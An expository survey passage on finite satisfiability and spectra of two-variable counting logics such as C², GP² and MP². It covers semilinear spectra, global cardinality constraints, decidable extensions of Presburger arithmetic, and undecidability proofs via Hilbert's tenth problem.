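The system is simpler for GC². The second part of its normal form restricts only pairs connected by an edge, so any two elements may stay unconnected. There are therefore no noisy pairs, and no type has to be rare. Placing N copies of a model side by side gives another model, so multiplying a solution by N gives another solution. This means a fractional solution is enough, because multiplying it by a common denominator gives a whole-number one. Finding whole-number solutions is NP-complete in general, but fractional solutions can be found in polynomial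 time. On an exponentially large system this takes exponential time, which is why GC² is in EXP while C² is NEXP-complete.

### Semilinear spectra

The linear conditions also determine which numbers of elements are possible. Suppose that no node is both green and red, that every green node has edges to exactly two red nodes, and that every red node has edges from exactly four green nodes. Let g and r be the numbers of green and red nodes. Counting the edges from green to red at both ends gives 2g = 4r, so g = 2r. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If r = 1, there are two green nodes, and each needs edges to two different red nodes, but there is only one. Suitable edges exist for every r ≥ 2. The spectrum therefore consists of the pairs (g, r) = (0,0), (4,2), (6,3), (8,4) and so on. It is semilinear because it is the union of a single point and the linear set with base (4,2) and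 period (2,1).

Kopczyński and Tan (2013), in *Regular graphs and the spectra of two-variable logic with counting*, proved that the spectrum of every C² sentence is semilinear and that an algorithm can compute it. A typical spectrum, like the one in the example, is described by linear equations for large numbers and a list of exceptions for small ones. Some decidable logics have sentences whose spectra are not semilinear. One is GP², which compares the counts of a node's neighbours.

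Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2025) gave a simpler proof in *Analysis of logics with arithmetic*, which makes the formula for the spectrum explicit. They separate a small part of each model, the core, from the rest. The core starts empty. If some 1-type occurs fewer than (2K+1)² times outside the core, they move its elements into the core. They do the same for any combination of two 1-types and a 2-type that occurs too rarely. Since there are only exponentially many types and combinations, the core has at most exponential size. Every type or combination that still occurs outside the core occurs often, so no noisy pairs remain there.

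The proof groups the elements outside the core by their 1-type, their 2-type towards each core element, and their number of counted edges to each type outside the core. The unknowns are now the numbers of elements in each group. Linear conditions ensure that core elements have the right number of counted edges, that the edge totals from both ends agree, and that each type outside the core occurs either many times or not at all. The types that occur have enough elements to place the edges, so the solutions correspond exactly to the models with this core. The formula for the whole spectrum is a disjunction over all possible cores.

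The spectrum of a C² sentence can be defined by an existential Presburger formula of size doubly exponential in the length of the sentence. (The paper's summary table lists the bound as exponential, but the theorem and its proof give doubly exponential.) For satisfiability, the formula's form matters more than its size, because each core has doubly exponentially many unknowns but only exponentially many constraints. By the theorem on sparse solutions that Kuncak and Rinard used for BAPA, exponentially many non-zero unknowns are enough. A nondeterministic algorithm can therefore guess a core and the non-zero unknowns, then solve a system of exponential size, so satisfiability is again in NEXP.

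### Global constraints

Once the spectrum is written as a formula, we can add conditions to it. A global cardinality constraint is a linear condition on the numbers of elements that satisfy given C² formulas with one free variable, such as "there are at least as many red nodes as green ones". In the example above, this constraint adds r ≥ g to the equation g = 2r. The only solution is g = r = 0, so no finite model of the sentence that satisfies the constraint has a green node. C² with global constraints can therefore express what BAPA expresses and also describe edges. Benedikt, Lu and Tan show that satisfiability remains in NEXP.

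This complexity bound also follows from a reduction that Sebastian Rudolph published in 2019. He worked with description logics, which are used to represent knowledge in databases and on the web, but Benedikt, Lu and Tan point out that his method carries over to C². The reduction replaces the linear constraints with ordinary counting quantifiers, so no new decision procedure is needed. A simple case makes this plausible. If no node is both green and red, the constraint k·|Green| ≤ |Red| can be expressed with a new relation F. Every green node must have F-edges to exactly k red nodes, and every red node must have an F-edge from at most one green node. In a finite structure, such edges exist exactly when the inequality holds. Sums can be handled by splitting a set into disjoint parts, as in the logic of Feferman and Vaught.

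The reduction handles only linear constraints, but the formula for the spectrum can be combined with any other arithmetic condition. If an extension of Presburger arithmetic is decidable, so is C² with global constraints from that extension. Benedikt, Lu and Tan give the complexity as NEXP or that of solving the constraints, whichever is greater.

### Which extensions of the arithmetic are decidable

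A first example is the constraint "the number of green nodes is a power of 2". It can be expressed in Büchi arithmetic, which adds to Presburger arithmetic a predicate V_b(x,y) for one fixed base b. The predicate is true when y is the largest power of b that divides x. For instance, V₃(12,3) is true, but V₂(12,2) is false because 4 also divides 12. So x is a power of b exactly when V_b(x,x) holds. Büchi arithmetic is decidable because finite automata that read numbers digit by digit in base b can check addition, order and V_b.

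Another decidable extension, due to Aleksei Semenov, adds the function 2^x, so a constraint can require that |Red| = 2^|Green|. *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026) observes that quantifier elimination is the more powerful method when only one predicate or function is added.

Adding a predicate for perfect squares makes the full theory of Presburger arithmetic undecidable. The predicate can be used to define squaring, because y = x² holds exactly when y and y + 2x + 1 are squares with no square strictly between them, and squaring defines multiplication. *On Variable-Bounded Non-Linear Expansions of Presburger Arithmetic* (2026) proves decidability for perfect powers, and for polynomials of degree at most 3, but only in formulas with a single variable, and the formula for a C² spectrum usually needs many.

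Using two number bases can also make Presburger arithmetic undecidable if the bases are multiplicatively independent, which means that no positive power of one equals a positive power of the other. The bases 2 and 3 are independent, but 4 and 8 are not, since 4³ = 8². Roger Villemaire showed in 1992 that V₂ and V₃ together define multiplication. The question stayed open for the weaker predicates "power of 2" and "power of 3" until 2021, when Philipp Hieronymi and Christian Schulz proved that this theory is also undecidable. They had to encode Turing machine runs directly, because multiplication is not definable from these two predicates.

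This result depends on the order relation. Hieronymi, Reitmeir and Wang (2026) proved in *Axiomatizations of Presburger Arithmetic with Predicates for Powers* that the theory of addition with powers of two bases is decidable without the order. This helps little with counting, which is usually done to compare numbers.

Restricting the quantifiers helps more. Toghrul Karimov and colleagues proved in 2025 that existential formulas with powers of α and powers of β are decidable for independent bases α and β. Nieuwveld extended this in 2026 to V_α and V_β for coprime bases, such as 2 and 3. The formula for a C² spectrum is existential, so these results are enough for global constraints without further quantifiers. For example, one can decide whether a C² sentence has a finite model with 2^a green nodes and 3^b red nodes for some natural numbers a and b. In the example with g = 2r, this would require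 2^a = 2·3^b. Since 3 does not divide a power of 2, b must be 0, which gives r = 1. This is the exception for which no suitable edges exist, so there is no such model.

### An even number of neighbours

All the extensions above apply to counts over the whole structure. At a single node, C² can still only compare a count with a fixed number, so it cannot express "every node has an even number of outgoing edges". *Two variable logic with ultimately periodic counting* (Benedikt, Kostylev and Tan, 2020) added a quantifier for such conditions. The formula ∃^S y φ(x,y) is true of x when the number of elements y that satisfy φ(x,y) belongs to the set S. S must be ultimately periodic, meaning a finite union of sets {a, a+p, a+2p, …}, where p may be 0. These are exactly the semilinear sets in one dimension. Examples are the even numbers and the set containing 3 and every number from 10 up. The quantifier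 also allows infinite counts.

Satisfiability for the resulting logic is decidable, over finite structures and over all structures. The spectra are again definable in Presburger arithmetic.

The proof extends Kopczyński and Tan's method for analysing C². It sorts the elements by their 1-type and by how many neighbours of each kind they have. There are only finitely many cases, because once a count exceeds a certain size, only its remainder after division by p matters. The elements of two different 1-types, together with the edges between them, form a bipartite graph, in which edges run only between a left side and a right side. Each side is divided into classes, and all the nodes in a class have the same prescribed degree (number of edges). A graph of this form is called biregular. The question is which class sizes allow such a graph to exist.

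Suppose first that there is only one kind of edge and every degree is a fixed number. Counting the edges from the left and from the right must give the same total. If there are at least 2δ² + 3 nodes, where δ is the largest degree, this condition is also sufficient for a graph with these degrees to exist. The construction first gives each node on the left its required number of edges, each leading to a separate node on the right. It then merges nodes on the right until they have their required degrees. Merging two nodes with a common neighbour would turn their edges to that neighbour into one, but in a large graph such merges can always be avoided.

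A periodic degree needs one more step. Suppose every green node has edges to exactly three red nodes, and every red node has an even number of edges from green nodes. The total from the green side is 3g, and from the red side it is an unknown multiple of 2, so the condition is

∃z (3g = 2z),

which holds exactly when g is even. To find the edges, the proof first pretends that there are z additional red nodes with two edges each, while the real ones have none. It then merges each additional node into a real one, which raises the degree of the real node by 2 and keeps it even. The two nodes must not have a common neighbour. At most δ² nodes can share a neighbour with a given node, so a class with more than δ² members always contains a suitable one.

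If a class with periodic degrees is smaller than that, the formula removes its nodes one at a time, choosing each node's neighbours and subtracting one from the number of edges each neighbour still needs. In the example, there must be at least three red nodes if there are any green ones. Every even g is then possible, because one can pair the green nodes and connect both members of each pair to the same three red nodes.

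The full proof must handle several kinds of edges at once, including the relation "no edge", because every pair of elements must have some 2-type. It also needs a version for directed graphs to describe the edges between elements of the same 1-type. Each case gives an existential Presburger formula, and checking the conjunction of these formulas decides the original sentence. The method relies on each count having its own condition to satisfy. A node with twice as many green neighbours as red ones may have 2 and 1, or 2,000 and 1,000, and no finite list of separate conditions on the two counts covers all such cases.

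## 2004 to 2025: comparing counts of a node's neighbours

C² can compare the number of a node's green neighbours with 5, but not with the number of its red neighbours. Logics that can compare two such counts have appeared since 2004. The early ones follow edges only forward.

### Counting successors

The successors of a node are the nodes to which it has an edge. A modal formula describes a node by its colours and its successors, which it may describe in the same way. The basic modal logic, K, has only two kinds of statement about successors, "some successor satisfies φ" and "every successor satisfies φ". Its satisfiability problem is PSPACE-complete.

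Presburger modal logic replaces these statements with linear inequalities between numbers of successors. Demri and Lugiez (2010) proved in *Complexity of Modal Logics with Presburger Constraints* that satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete. Their algorithm resembles Richard Ladner's algorithm for K, which explores a tree-shaped model branch by branch and so never stores the whole tree.

In 2004, Helmut Seidl, Thomas Schwentick, Anca Muscholl and Peter Habermehl introduced a logic for trees, such as XML documents, in which a node may have any number of children. It combines linear conditions on the numbers of children with recursion, which lets formulas descend to any depth. *Beyond Regularity for Presburger Modal Logics* (2012) gives its complexity as exponential time. *On the Count of Trees* (2010) points out that a formula can compare only numbers of siblings, not numbers of nodes in distant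 parts of the tree.

In 2017 Franz Baader introduced a description logic that applies quantifier-free BAPA to the successors of each node. A formula can compare the sizes of sets of successors and require, for example, that one set contains another. Bednarczyk notes that adding Presburger conditions to K or the basic description logic ALC does not make either harder to decide. Kupke and colleagues (2015) give the bounds for Presburger modal logic as PSPACE for a formula about one node and exponential time if every node must also satisfy a further condition.

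All these logics count only outgoing edges, which makes finite models easy to build. Suppose we know how many successors of each kind to give each kind of node. We can then create enough nodes of each kind and choose each node's successors independently. These choices cannot conflict, because no formula counts incoming edges. If formulas also count incoming edges, every edge affects the counts at both of its ends. Whether satisfiability is still decidable in that case was open until 2021.

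### The logic GP²

Bednarczyk, Orłowska and colleagues (2021), in *On Classical Decidable Logics extended with Percentage Quantifiers and Arithmetics*, answered it for a logic that is now known as GP², the two-variable guarded fragment with local Presburger quantifiers. Its formulas use two variables, x and y, with colours, binary relations and equality, but no names for single elements. They combine smaller formulas with "and", "or" and "not", and they may contain three kinds of quantifier:

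- guarded quantifiers, as in ∃y (R(x,y) ∧ φ(x,y)) and ∀y (R(x,y) → φ(x,y));
- quantifiers over a formula with one free variable, as in ∃x φ(x) and ∀x φ(x), which need no guard;
- local Presburger quantifiers, in which every count has the form #y[r(x,y) ∧ φ(x,y)], where the guard r(x,y) is R(x,y) or R(y,x) for some relation R and φ is again a GP² formula.

Besides equations and inequalities, these quantifiers may use congruences modulo a fixed number. A single inequality can mix relations and directions. For example,

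#y[A(x,y)] + 2·#y[B(x,y)] − 3·#y[C(y,x)] ≥ 0

compares outgoing A-edges and B-edges with incoming C-edges. The formulas in brackets may also mention x, so #y[E(x,y) ∧ E(y,x)] counts the nodes that have edges to and from x. Percentages are another special case. "Exactly half of x's successors are green" becomes

2·#y[E(x,y) ∧ Green(y)] − #y[E(x,y)] = 0.

GP² contains GC², because "at least k" is a Presburger quantifier with a single count. GP² does not contain C², because every count in GP² must have a guard, so it cannot count the nodes that are not neighbours of x. C² does not contain GP² either, because it cannot compare two counts at a node.

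Decidability requires the restriction to two variables. The condition #y[F(x,y)] ≤ 1 forces the relation F to be a function, and Erich Grädel showed in 1999 that guarded logic with three variables and one such function is undecidable. Bednarczyk and colleagues proved that three variables and percentages of a node's successors are enough to make a logic undecidable.

### Splitting and merging nodes

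Bednarczyk and colleagues decide GP² by translating its sentences into C², even though C² can compare counts only with fixed numbers. The translation splits nodes.

For the condition "x has as many green successors as red ones", the allowed pairs of counts form a linear set with base (0,0) and period (1,1). We can split a node with three green and three red successors into four nodes of the same colour as the original. One represents the base and has no successors. The other three represent the period, and each has one green and one red successor. The split does not change any count at the successors, since each still has an edge from exactly one of the four nodes. After the split, every node's pair of counts is either (0,0) or (1,1), which C² can express with "exactly 0" and "exactly 1".

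In general, the Presburger conditions define a semilinear set of vectors, each listing how many neighbours a node may have for each 2-type. Every node then splits into one base node and some number of period nodes. The C² sentence requires every node to have a base or period vector. It also requires that, for each period node, some base node has the same 1-type and a vector from the same linear set.

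The proof turns a finite model of the C² sentence back into a model of the original sentence by merging each period node with a suitable base node, which adds their counts. If the two nodes had a common neighbour, two edges would become one and the counts would be wrong. The proof therefore takes many disjoint copies of the model and divides them into three groups. It merges the period nodes of each group only with base nodes of the next group, where the last group wraps around to the first, so the two merged nodes always come from different copies.

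The translation can produce a very long C² sentence. The sentence has to list all the 2-types, whose number is exponential in the number of relations, and all the base and period vectors, whose number can be doubly exponential. Deciding a C² sentence takes nondeterministic exponential time in its length, so the whole procedure takes nondeterministic triply exponential time (3NEXP). The paper asked whether it was necessary to go through semilinear sets.

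The result also settled the question about incoming edges for modal and description logics, because those logics translate directly into GP². Bednarczyk and colleagues also proved that it is decidable whether a GP² sentence guarantees a positive answer to a given database query in every finite model. Here, a query tests for the existence of elements with certain colours and certain edges between them.

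### Exponential time, if models may be infinite

Lu and Tan lowered the bound to EXP, but for a different problem. They ask whether a sentence has any model, finite or infinite, and they allow ∞ as the value of a count.

Their algorithm starts with every triple (π, η, π′) allowed by the counting-free parts of the sentence, where π and π′ are 1-types and η is a non-null 2-type. Such a triple describes an edge of kind η from an element of type π to one of type π′. For each triple, the algorithm checks whether an element of type π can satisfy all its linear conditions with at least one such neighbour, using only the remaining triples. If not, it deletes the triple and its reverse. It also deletes any 1-type that has no triples left but whose conditions require neighbours. A deletion can make other triples impossible, so it repeats the checks until nothing changes. The sentence is satisfiable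 exactly when some 1-type remains.

With n colours and m relations, the algorithm needs at most 2^(4n+8m) checks. Each check concerns a system with few constraints but exponentially many unknowns, so it is in NP by the theorem on sparse solutions. The algorithm therefore runs in exponential time.

If every surviving 1-type still has a triple, we can build a model that is an infinite tree. We start with one element, give it new neighbours according to a solution of its linear system, then do the same for each new neighbour, and so on forever. Each new element already has its parent as a neighbour, so the check requires a solution with at least one neighbour of the given kind.

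This construction does not work for finite models. Lu and Tan give the example "every element has exactly two outgoing edges and at most one incoming edge", which is true in an infinite binary tree with edges from parents to children. No finite graph satisfies it, because the outgoing edges would outnumber the incoming ones. The algorithm accepts the sentence because it checks each element's conditions separately and never compares totals over the whole structure.

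Bednarczyk and Fiuk (2022) independently found the same exponential bound in *Presburger Büchi Tree Automata with Applications to Logics with Expressive Counting*. They translated GP² into automata that read infinite trees and check linear inequalities over the labels of each node's children.

For finite satisfiability, 3NEXP therefore remained the best known upper bound until Benedikt and colleagues proved in 2025 that it is in EXP as well. The EXP bound is tight, because two-variable guarded logic is EXP-hard even without counting.

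### Behaviour vectors

The proof from 2025 begins with a normal form:

∀x γ(x) ∧ for each relation R: ∀x ∀y (R(x,y) ∧ x ≠ y → α_R(x,y)) ∧ for each colour U: ∀x (U(x) → P_U(x)).

The formulas γ and α_R contain no quantifiers, and P_U is a Presburger quantifier in which every count has the simple form #y[R(x,y) ∧ x ≠ y]. For the condition "x has as many green successors as red ones", we introduce two relations, G and H. G holds for the edges from x to green nodes, and H for the edges from x to red nodes. A new colour U marks the nodes that must satisfy the condition, and P_U becomes

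#y[G(x,y) ∧ x ≠ y] − #y[H(x,y) ∧ x ≠ y] = 0.

Replacing all the conditions in this way, from the innermost outwards, takes only linear time.

The behaviour vector of a node has one entry for each combination of a non-null 2-type η and a 1-type π′. The entry is the number of neighbours that have 1-type π′ and are connected to the node by η. For example, if a node has edges to two green nodes, and edges both to and from one red node, its behaviour vector has a 2 at "forwards only, green", a 1 at "both ways, red" and 0 everywhere else. With n colours and m relations, the vector has (4ᵐ − 1)·2^(n+m) entries. The exponent is n+m rather than n because a 1-type here also specifies which relations hold between an element and itself.

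The normal form determines which behaviour vectors a node of 1-type π may have. If the sentence forbids a combination of η and π′ at such a node, the corresponding entry must be 0. For every colour U in π, the condition P_U becomes a linear condition on the entries. The set B_π of allowed vectors is therefore the solution set of a linear system with exponentially many unknowns but at most n counting conditions. B_π can be infinite, for example when the condition is "as many green successors as red ones".

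If some 1-type allows the zero vector, a single node of that type with no edges is a model, so the formula is satisfiable. We can therefore assume that every node needs at least one neighbour.

### The matching condition

Now take a finite model and add up the behaviour vectors of all nodes of 1-type π. Call the sum g_π. Its entry g_π(η, π′) is the number of connections of kind η from nodes of type π to nodes of type π′. Counting the same connections from the other end must give the same number, so

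g_π(η, π′) = g_π′(η̄, π),

where η̄ is η with its direction reversed. This is the matching condition. It was missing from the algorithm for infinite models, and it rules out the sentence with two outgoing edges and at most one incoming edge.

The main step of the proof is to show the converse. If there are vectors g_π, not all zero, such that each g_π is a sum of vectors from B_π and all the matching conditions hold, then the sentence has a finite model.

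To construct it, we create one node of type π for each summand of g_π and give it the number of loose edge ends of each kind specified by the summand. The matching condition ensures that there are equally many ends on both sides, so we can join them in pairs. Every node then has the required behaviour vector. But we may have joined the same two nodes more than once, so the result is a pseudo-model, which is a graph that satisfies all the conditions but may have parallel edges.

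An example is the sentence "every node is either red or green, every red node has exactly two green neighbours, and every green node has exactly two red neighbours", with edges only between nodes of different colours. The only allowed behaviour vector of a red node is a 2 for its green neighbours, and that of a green node is a 2 for its red neighbours. The sums g_red and g_green are therefore even, and the matching condition requires them to be equal. The smallest non-zero solution is 2 = 2, which describes one red node r and one green node g joined by two parallel edges. A simple graph has no parallel edges, so r would have only one green neighbour.

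To repair this, make a copy of the graph with nodes r′ and g′, also joined by two edges. Take one edge between r and g and one between r′ and g′, and swap their green ends. The edges are now

r–g, r–g′, r′–g′ and r′–g,

which form a cycle of length four. Each red node has two different green neighbours, and each green node has two different red ones.

This works for every pseudo-model. Each round starts by copying the whole graph. Then, for every pair of nodes v and u with parallel edges, it replaces one of these edges and its copy with an edge from v to u′ and one from v′ to u. A node and its copy have the same 1-type, so all behaviour vectors stay the same. Each round leaves one fewer edge between v and u, so if k > 1 is the largest number of parallel edges between two nodes, k − 1 rounds produce a graph without parallel edges.

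Finally, all pairs of nodes that are still unconnected get the null 2-type. This is allowed because the logic is guarded, so the second part of the normal form restricts only pairs joined by an edge, and every count ranges over neighbours. In C², a sentence can require a connection between any two green nodes, so placing two copies side by side could produce a graph that violates the sentence.

### The Kleene star of a solution set

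It remains to decide whether suitable sums g_π exist. This is difficult because the number of summands in g_π is the number of nodes of type π, which we do not know in advance. The Kleene star of B_π is the set of all finite sums of vectors from B_π, including the empty sum 0, where the same vector may occur more than once.

If the conditions on one node are the equations Ax = c, then the sum over N nodes satisfies Ax = Nc. These summed equations, with N as another unknown, are not sufficient, because they can have solutions that are not sums of allowed vectors. For example, no node satisfies the condition "twice the number of green neighbours equals 1", so there are no allowed vectors. But for N = 2 the equation becomes "twice the number of green neighbours equals 2", which has the solution 1.

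Benedikt and colleagues instead represent each solution as a path through a network. Suppose that a node's numbers of green and red neighbours, g and r, must satisfy 2g + 3r = 6. We build up the left-hand side one neighbour at a time, so that a green neighbour adds 2 and a red one adds 3. If we always take the green neighbours first, there are two paths from 0 to 6:

0 → 2 → 4 → 6 (three green neighbours),
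0 → 3 → 6 (two red neighbours).

A sum of solutions corresponds to a flow through this network. If five nodes have three green neighbours and one node has two red neighbours, then five units flow along the upper path and one along the lower. At every point between the start and the end, the flow in must equal the flow out. Conversely, by a classical theorem on networks, every whole-number flow that meets this condition decomposes into paths, each of which is an allowed vector. Neither the number of nodes nor the constant 6 appears in the equations. Since each node has at most n counting conditions, the network has only exponential size.

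A condition such as g − r = 1 has infinitely many solutions, and a finite network cannot contain them all. But every solution is at least as large, in each entry, as some minimal solution, and the difference between the two solves the same equations with right-hand side zero. For g − r = 1, the only minimal solution is (1,0), and the possible differences are the vectors (k,k). The network therefore needs to contain only the minimal solutions, whose entries have a known bound. Every vector in the Kleene star is then the sum of a vector y₁, which comes from a flow, and a vector y₂, which satisfies Ay₂ = 0.

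In addition, y₂ must be 0 whenever y₁ is 0. Without this condition, the vector (1,1) would count as a sum of solutions of g − r = 1, with y₁ = (0,0) and y₂ = (1,1). But every node has more green neighbours than red ones, so the green total must exceed the red total in every non-empty sum.

### From NEXP to EXP

All the conditions together form a system of exponential size. A nondeterministic algorithm can guess a solution in natural numbers, so finite satisfiability for GP² is in NEXP.

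The proof reaches EXP with the same idea as Pratt-Hartmann's proof for GC². If every positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, it is enough to find a solution in fractions, which takes only exponential time here. This idea requires the system to be homogeneous, meaning that no condition contains a constant other than zero.

The matching conditions and the flow equations are already homogeneous, and so is Ay₂ = 0. The remaining obstacle is the condition "if y₁ = 0, then y₂ = 0", which is not linear. Benedikt and colleagues replace it with the inequality

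(sum of the entries of y₂) ≤ M · (sum of the entries of y₁),

where M is a very large fixed number. If y₁ = 0, the inequality forces y₂ = 0, as required. If y₁ is not zero, the inequality might exclude some solutions. But Papadimitriou's theorem provides a bound such that, if the original system has any solution, it has one in which no value exceeds the bound. With M large enough, this solution satisfies the inequality. M has exponentially many digits, which exponential time is enough to compute and use. The proof also covers Presburger quantifiers with congruences, such as "the number of green neighbours minus the number of red ones is even".

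### Why the number of nodes is lost

In the example with red and green nodes, the solution to the equations had two nodes, but the repaired graph had four. The equations also have solutions with one node of each colour, although no graph of that size satisfies the sentence. Copying and swapping preserves the proportions between the 1-types but not the number of nodes. The linear system therefore decides whether a finite model exists, but it does not determine how many nodes of each type a model can have.

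For GP², no linear system could do so in general. Benedikt and colleagues prove this with a sentence about graphs in which every node is either green or red. It requires that

- every green node has edges to as many green nodes as red ones, and
- every red node has an edge from exactly one green node.

Let a be the number of green nodes and b the number of red ones. By the second condition, b is the number of edges from green to red nodes. By the first, this equals the number of edges between green nodes, which is at most a(a − 1). Every smaller number is also possible, so the spectrum consists of all pairs (a, b) with b ≤ a(a − 1).

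This set is not semilinear. If a Presburger formula defined it, another could define the set of pairs (a, b) in which b is the largest possible for a. Those pairs lie on the parabola b = a(a − 1), which has no three points on a straight line, so the earlier argument about n = m² applies.

The linear system accepts far more pairs. One of its solutions describes two green nodes, with 100 parallel edges between them in each direction, and 200 red nodes. A real graph with two green nodes can have at most two red ones. Copying and swapping eventually produces a model with 100 times as many red nodes as green ones, but that model has many more green nodes.

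C² with global constraints is decidable because the spectra of C² formulas are semilinear, so one can add a further linear condition on the numbers of nodes to those that describe the spectrum. This method fails for GP². In 2025 Benedikt and colleagues left open whether GP² with global constraints is decidable, and in October 2026 they proved that it is.

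## 2021: mixing local and global counts makes satisfiability undecidable

GP² can compare counts of a node's neighbours only with one another or with fixed numbers. Dropping the guards from its quantifiers gives the logic P², whose Presburger quantifiers can count all nodes y that satisfy any P² formula φ(x,y), whether or not they are neighbours of x. P² contains both C² and GP². Benedikt and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that P² can also express global constraints that GP² cannot, such as "more nodes are red than green".

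The decisive addition is that a single inequality may contain local and global counts together. For example,

#y[E(x,y) ∧ Green(y)] − #y[Red(y)] = 0

is true at x when x has edges to exactly as many green nodes as there are red nodes in the whole graph. The red nodes may be anywhere, and x need not have an edge to any of them.

The modal version, MP², keeps this feature but is otherwise much more restricted. Every MP² formula describes a single node. Each count has the form #y[E(x,y) ∧ φ(y)], #y[E(y,x) ∧ φ(y)] or #y[φ(y)], where φ is again an MP² formula. MP² has only one edge relation and no separate quantifiers ∀ and ∃, but counts can replace the quantifiers. For instance, "every node satisfies φ" becomes #y[¬φ(y)] = 0. Satisfiability is undecidable for full MP², but decidable for formulas with only local counts, because these belong to GP².

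### Hilbert's tenth problem

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure that determines whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no such procedure exists, completing work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. There is also no such procedure for solutions in natural numbers.

Any polynomial equation can be broken into very simple ones by moving negative terms to the other side and introducing a new unknown for each intermediate result. For example, x² = y + 1 becomes the system

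e = 1,
x′ = x·e,
p = x·x′,
p = y + e.

The unknown x′ is a copy of x, so the equation for p has three different unknowns. Therefore, no algorithm decides whether a system of equations of the forms u = 1, u = v + w and u = v·w has a solution in natural numbers.

Bednarczyk and colleagues had the idea of expressing such systems by counts in finite structures. Benedikt, Lu, Boris Motik and Tan adapted it to MP². *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2024) gives the full proof.

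### From equations to edges

Each unknown has its own colour, and the unknown's value is the number of nodes with that colour. Let U, V and W be the colours for u, v and w. No node has two of these colours.

The equation u = 1 becomes #y[U(y)] = 1. The equation u = v + w could also become a global condition, #y[U(y)] − #y[V(y)] − #y[W(y)] = 0, but Benedikt, Lu and Tan instead use edges to pair the nodes in U with the nodes in V or W. Every node in V or W must have an edge to exactly one node in U, and every node in U must have an edge from exactly one node in V or W.

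Multiplication needs edges, because linear conditions on the three sizes cannot express u = v·w. The proof imposes two conditions:

- every node in V has edges to as many nodes in U as W has elements;
- every node in U has an edge from exactly one node in V.

In symbols, every node x must satisfy

V(x) → #y[E(x,y) ∧ U(y)] − #y[W(y)] = 0,
U(x) → #y[E(y,x) ∧ V(y)] = 1.

We can count the edges from V to U in two ways. Each of the v nodes in V has w edges to U, which gives v·w edges. Each of the u nodes in U has one edge from V, which gives u edges. Hence u = v·w.

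For 2·3 = 6, let V consist of a₁ and a₂, W of b₁, b₂ and b₃, and U of c₁, …, c₆. The edges are

a₁ → c₁, c₂, c₃,
a₂ → c₄, c₅, c₆.

Both a₁ and a₂ have three edges to U, and W has three elements. Each of the six nodes in U has one incoming edge. A seventh node in U would have no incoming edge, because the six edges from a₁ and a₂ already end at the other six nodes. If U had only five nodes, two of the six edges would end at the same node. The nodes b₁, b₂ and b₃ have no edges and only determine how many edges a₁ and a₂ must have.

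Only the condition on V needs to mix local and global counts. If we replace the size of W with the fixed number 3, GC² can express the condition, but it gives only the linear equation u = 3v. If we instead replace the size of W with the number of edges from x to nodes in W, GP² can express the condition, but this number can differ between a₁ and a₂, and nothing connects it to the size of W.

An unknown can occur in several equations, and the edges for one equation must not affect the conditions for another. Benedikt, Lu and Tan therefore give each equation its own copy of every set. They add one colour per equation, apply each equation's conditions only to nodes of its colour, and require all copies of a set to have the same size. The system for x² = y + 1 has the solution x = x′ = 2, y = 3, p = 4 and e = 1. Each equation's copies then contain 2 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 12 nodes in total, so the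 four equations give a graph with 48 nodes.

Every solution of the system yields a graph that satisfies the formula. Conversely, the sizes of the sets in any finite model give a solution. An algorithm for satisfiability in MP² would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem, so no such algorithm exists. Satisfiability is also undecidable for P², which contains MP², and for GNNs that mix sums over neighbours with a global readout, because these GNNs can compute every MP² formula.

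For MP², unlike C², no computable function bounds the size of a satisfiable formula's smallest model. If one did, testing every graph up to that size would decide satisfiability.

### "Exactly half" is enough

Bednarczyk and colleagues proved undecidability for a much weaker form of counting, percentage quantifiers. They were interested in statistical statements, such as that a candidate needs at least 51% of the votes. A global percentage quantifier states that exactly q% of all elements y satisfy φ(x,y). A local one gives the percentage among only the elements to which x has an edge of a given kind. Adding just the global quantifier "exactly 50%" makes two-variable logic undecidable.

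In 1999 Grädel, Otto and Rosen had already proved that two-variable logic is undecidable with a quantifier for "as many elements satisfy φ as ψ". "Exactly half" can express this comparison indirectly if the two sets lie in different halves of the structure. If H contains exactly half of all elements, S is a subset of H, and T lies outside H, then removing S from H and adding T gives a set with exactly half of all elements if and only if S and T have the same size.

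We can check the multiplication 2·3 = 6 in this way if we add one uncoloured node d, so that there are twelve nodes. Let H be {c₁, …, c₆}. The other half then consists of a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂, b₃ and d. For the node a₁, remove from H the nodes to which a₁ has edges and add the nodes in W. This gives

{c₄, c₅, c₆, b₁, b₂, b₃},

which is again half of the structure, so a₁ has as many edges to U as W has elements. For the node c₁, remove c₁ itself from H and add the nodes in V with an edge to c₁. This gives

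{c₂, c₃, c₄, c₅, c₆, a₁},

which also has six elements, so c₁ has exactly one incoming edge. In general, each equation needs its own division into halves, because an unknown can be on the left of one equation and on the right of another.

The set this quantifier measures depends on the edges of x, although Bednarczyk and colleagues call the quantifier global. It therefore compares the number of neighbours of x with the size of the whole structure, mixing local and global counts as MP² does.

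Local percentages have the same effect if the logic can force some relation to connect all pairs of elements, because counting an element's neighbours in that relation then counts over the whole structure. Two-variable logic can do this with the sentence ∀x ∀y All(x,y), where All is a new relation, so it is also undecidable with local percentages. For the same reason, combining C² and GP² gives an undecidable logic, although each is decidable on its own. C² can express the sentence about All, and the local inequalities of GP² can then count globally with All as the guard.

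The guarded two-variable logic cannot express ∀x ∀y All(x,y) by itself, but it can with global percentages. Let H again contain exactly half of all elements. The formula requires, for every x, that the elements in H to which x has an All-edge make up half of the structure, and that those outside H make up the other half. Every x then has an All-edge to every element. Guarded two-variable logic is therefore undecidable with global percentages. With only local percentages, it is part of GP² and remains decidable.

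### Counting only outgoing edges

The reduction counts edges at both ends. Baader, Bednarczyk and Rudolph (2020), in *Satisfiability and Query Answering in Description Logics*, had already shown how much depends on this. Their description logic, ALCSCC⁺⁺, applies quantifier-free BAPA at each element x. The name of a relation stands for the set of successors of x in this relation, and a colour stands for the set of all elements with this colour. For example, the condition

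|likes ∩ Car| = |Car|

describes car lovers, who like every car in the structure. Baader's logic from 2017 cannot describe them, because there a colour stood only for the successors of x with this colour.

ALCSCC⁺⁺ mixes local and global counts freely, but its satisfiability problem is still decidable and is NEXP-complete. Satisfiability is already NEXP-complete for the basic description logic ALC with separate global constraints, so mixing the counts does not make the problem harder. MP² formulas that count only outgoing edges translate directly into ALCSCC⁺⁺, so their satisfiability problem is also in NEXP.

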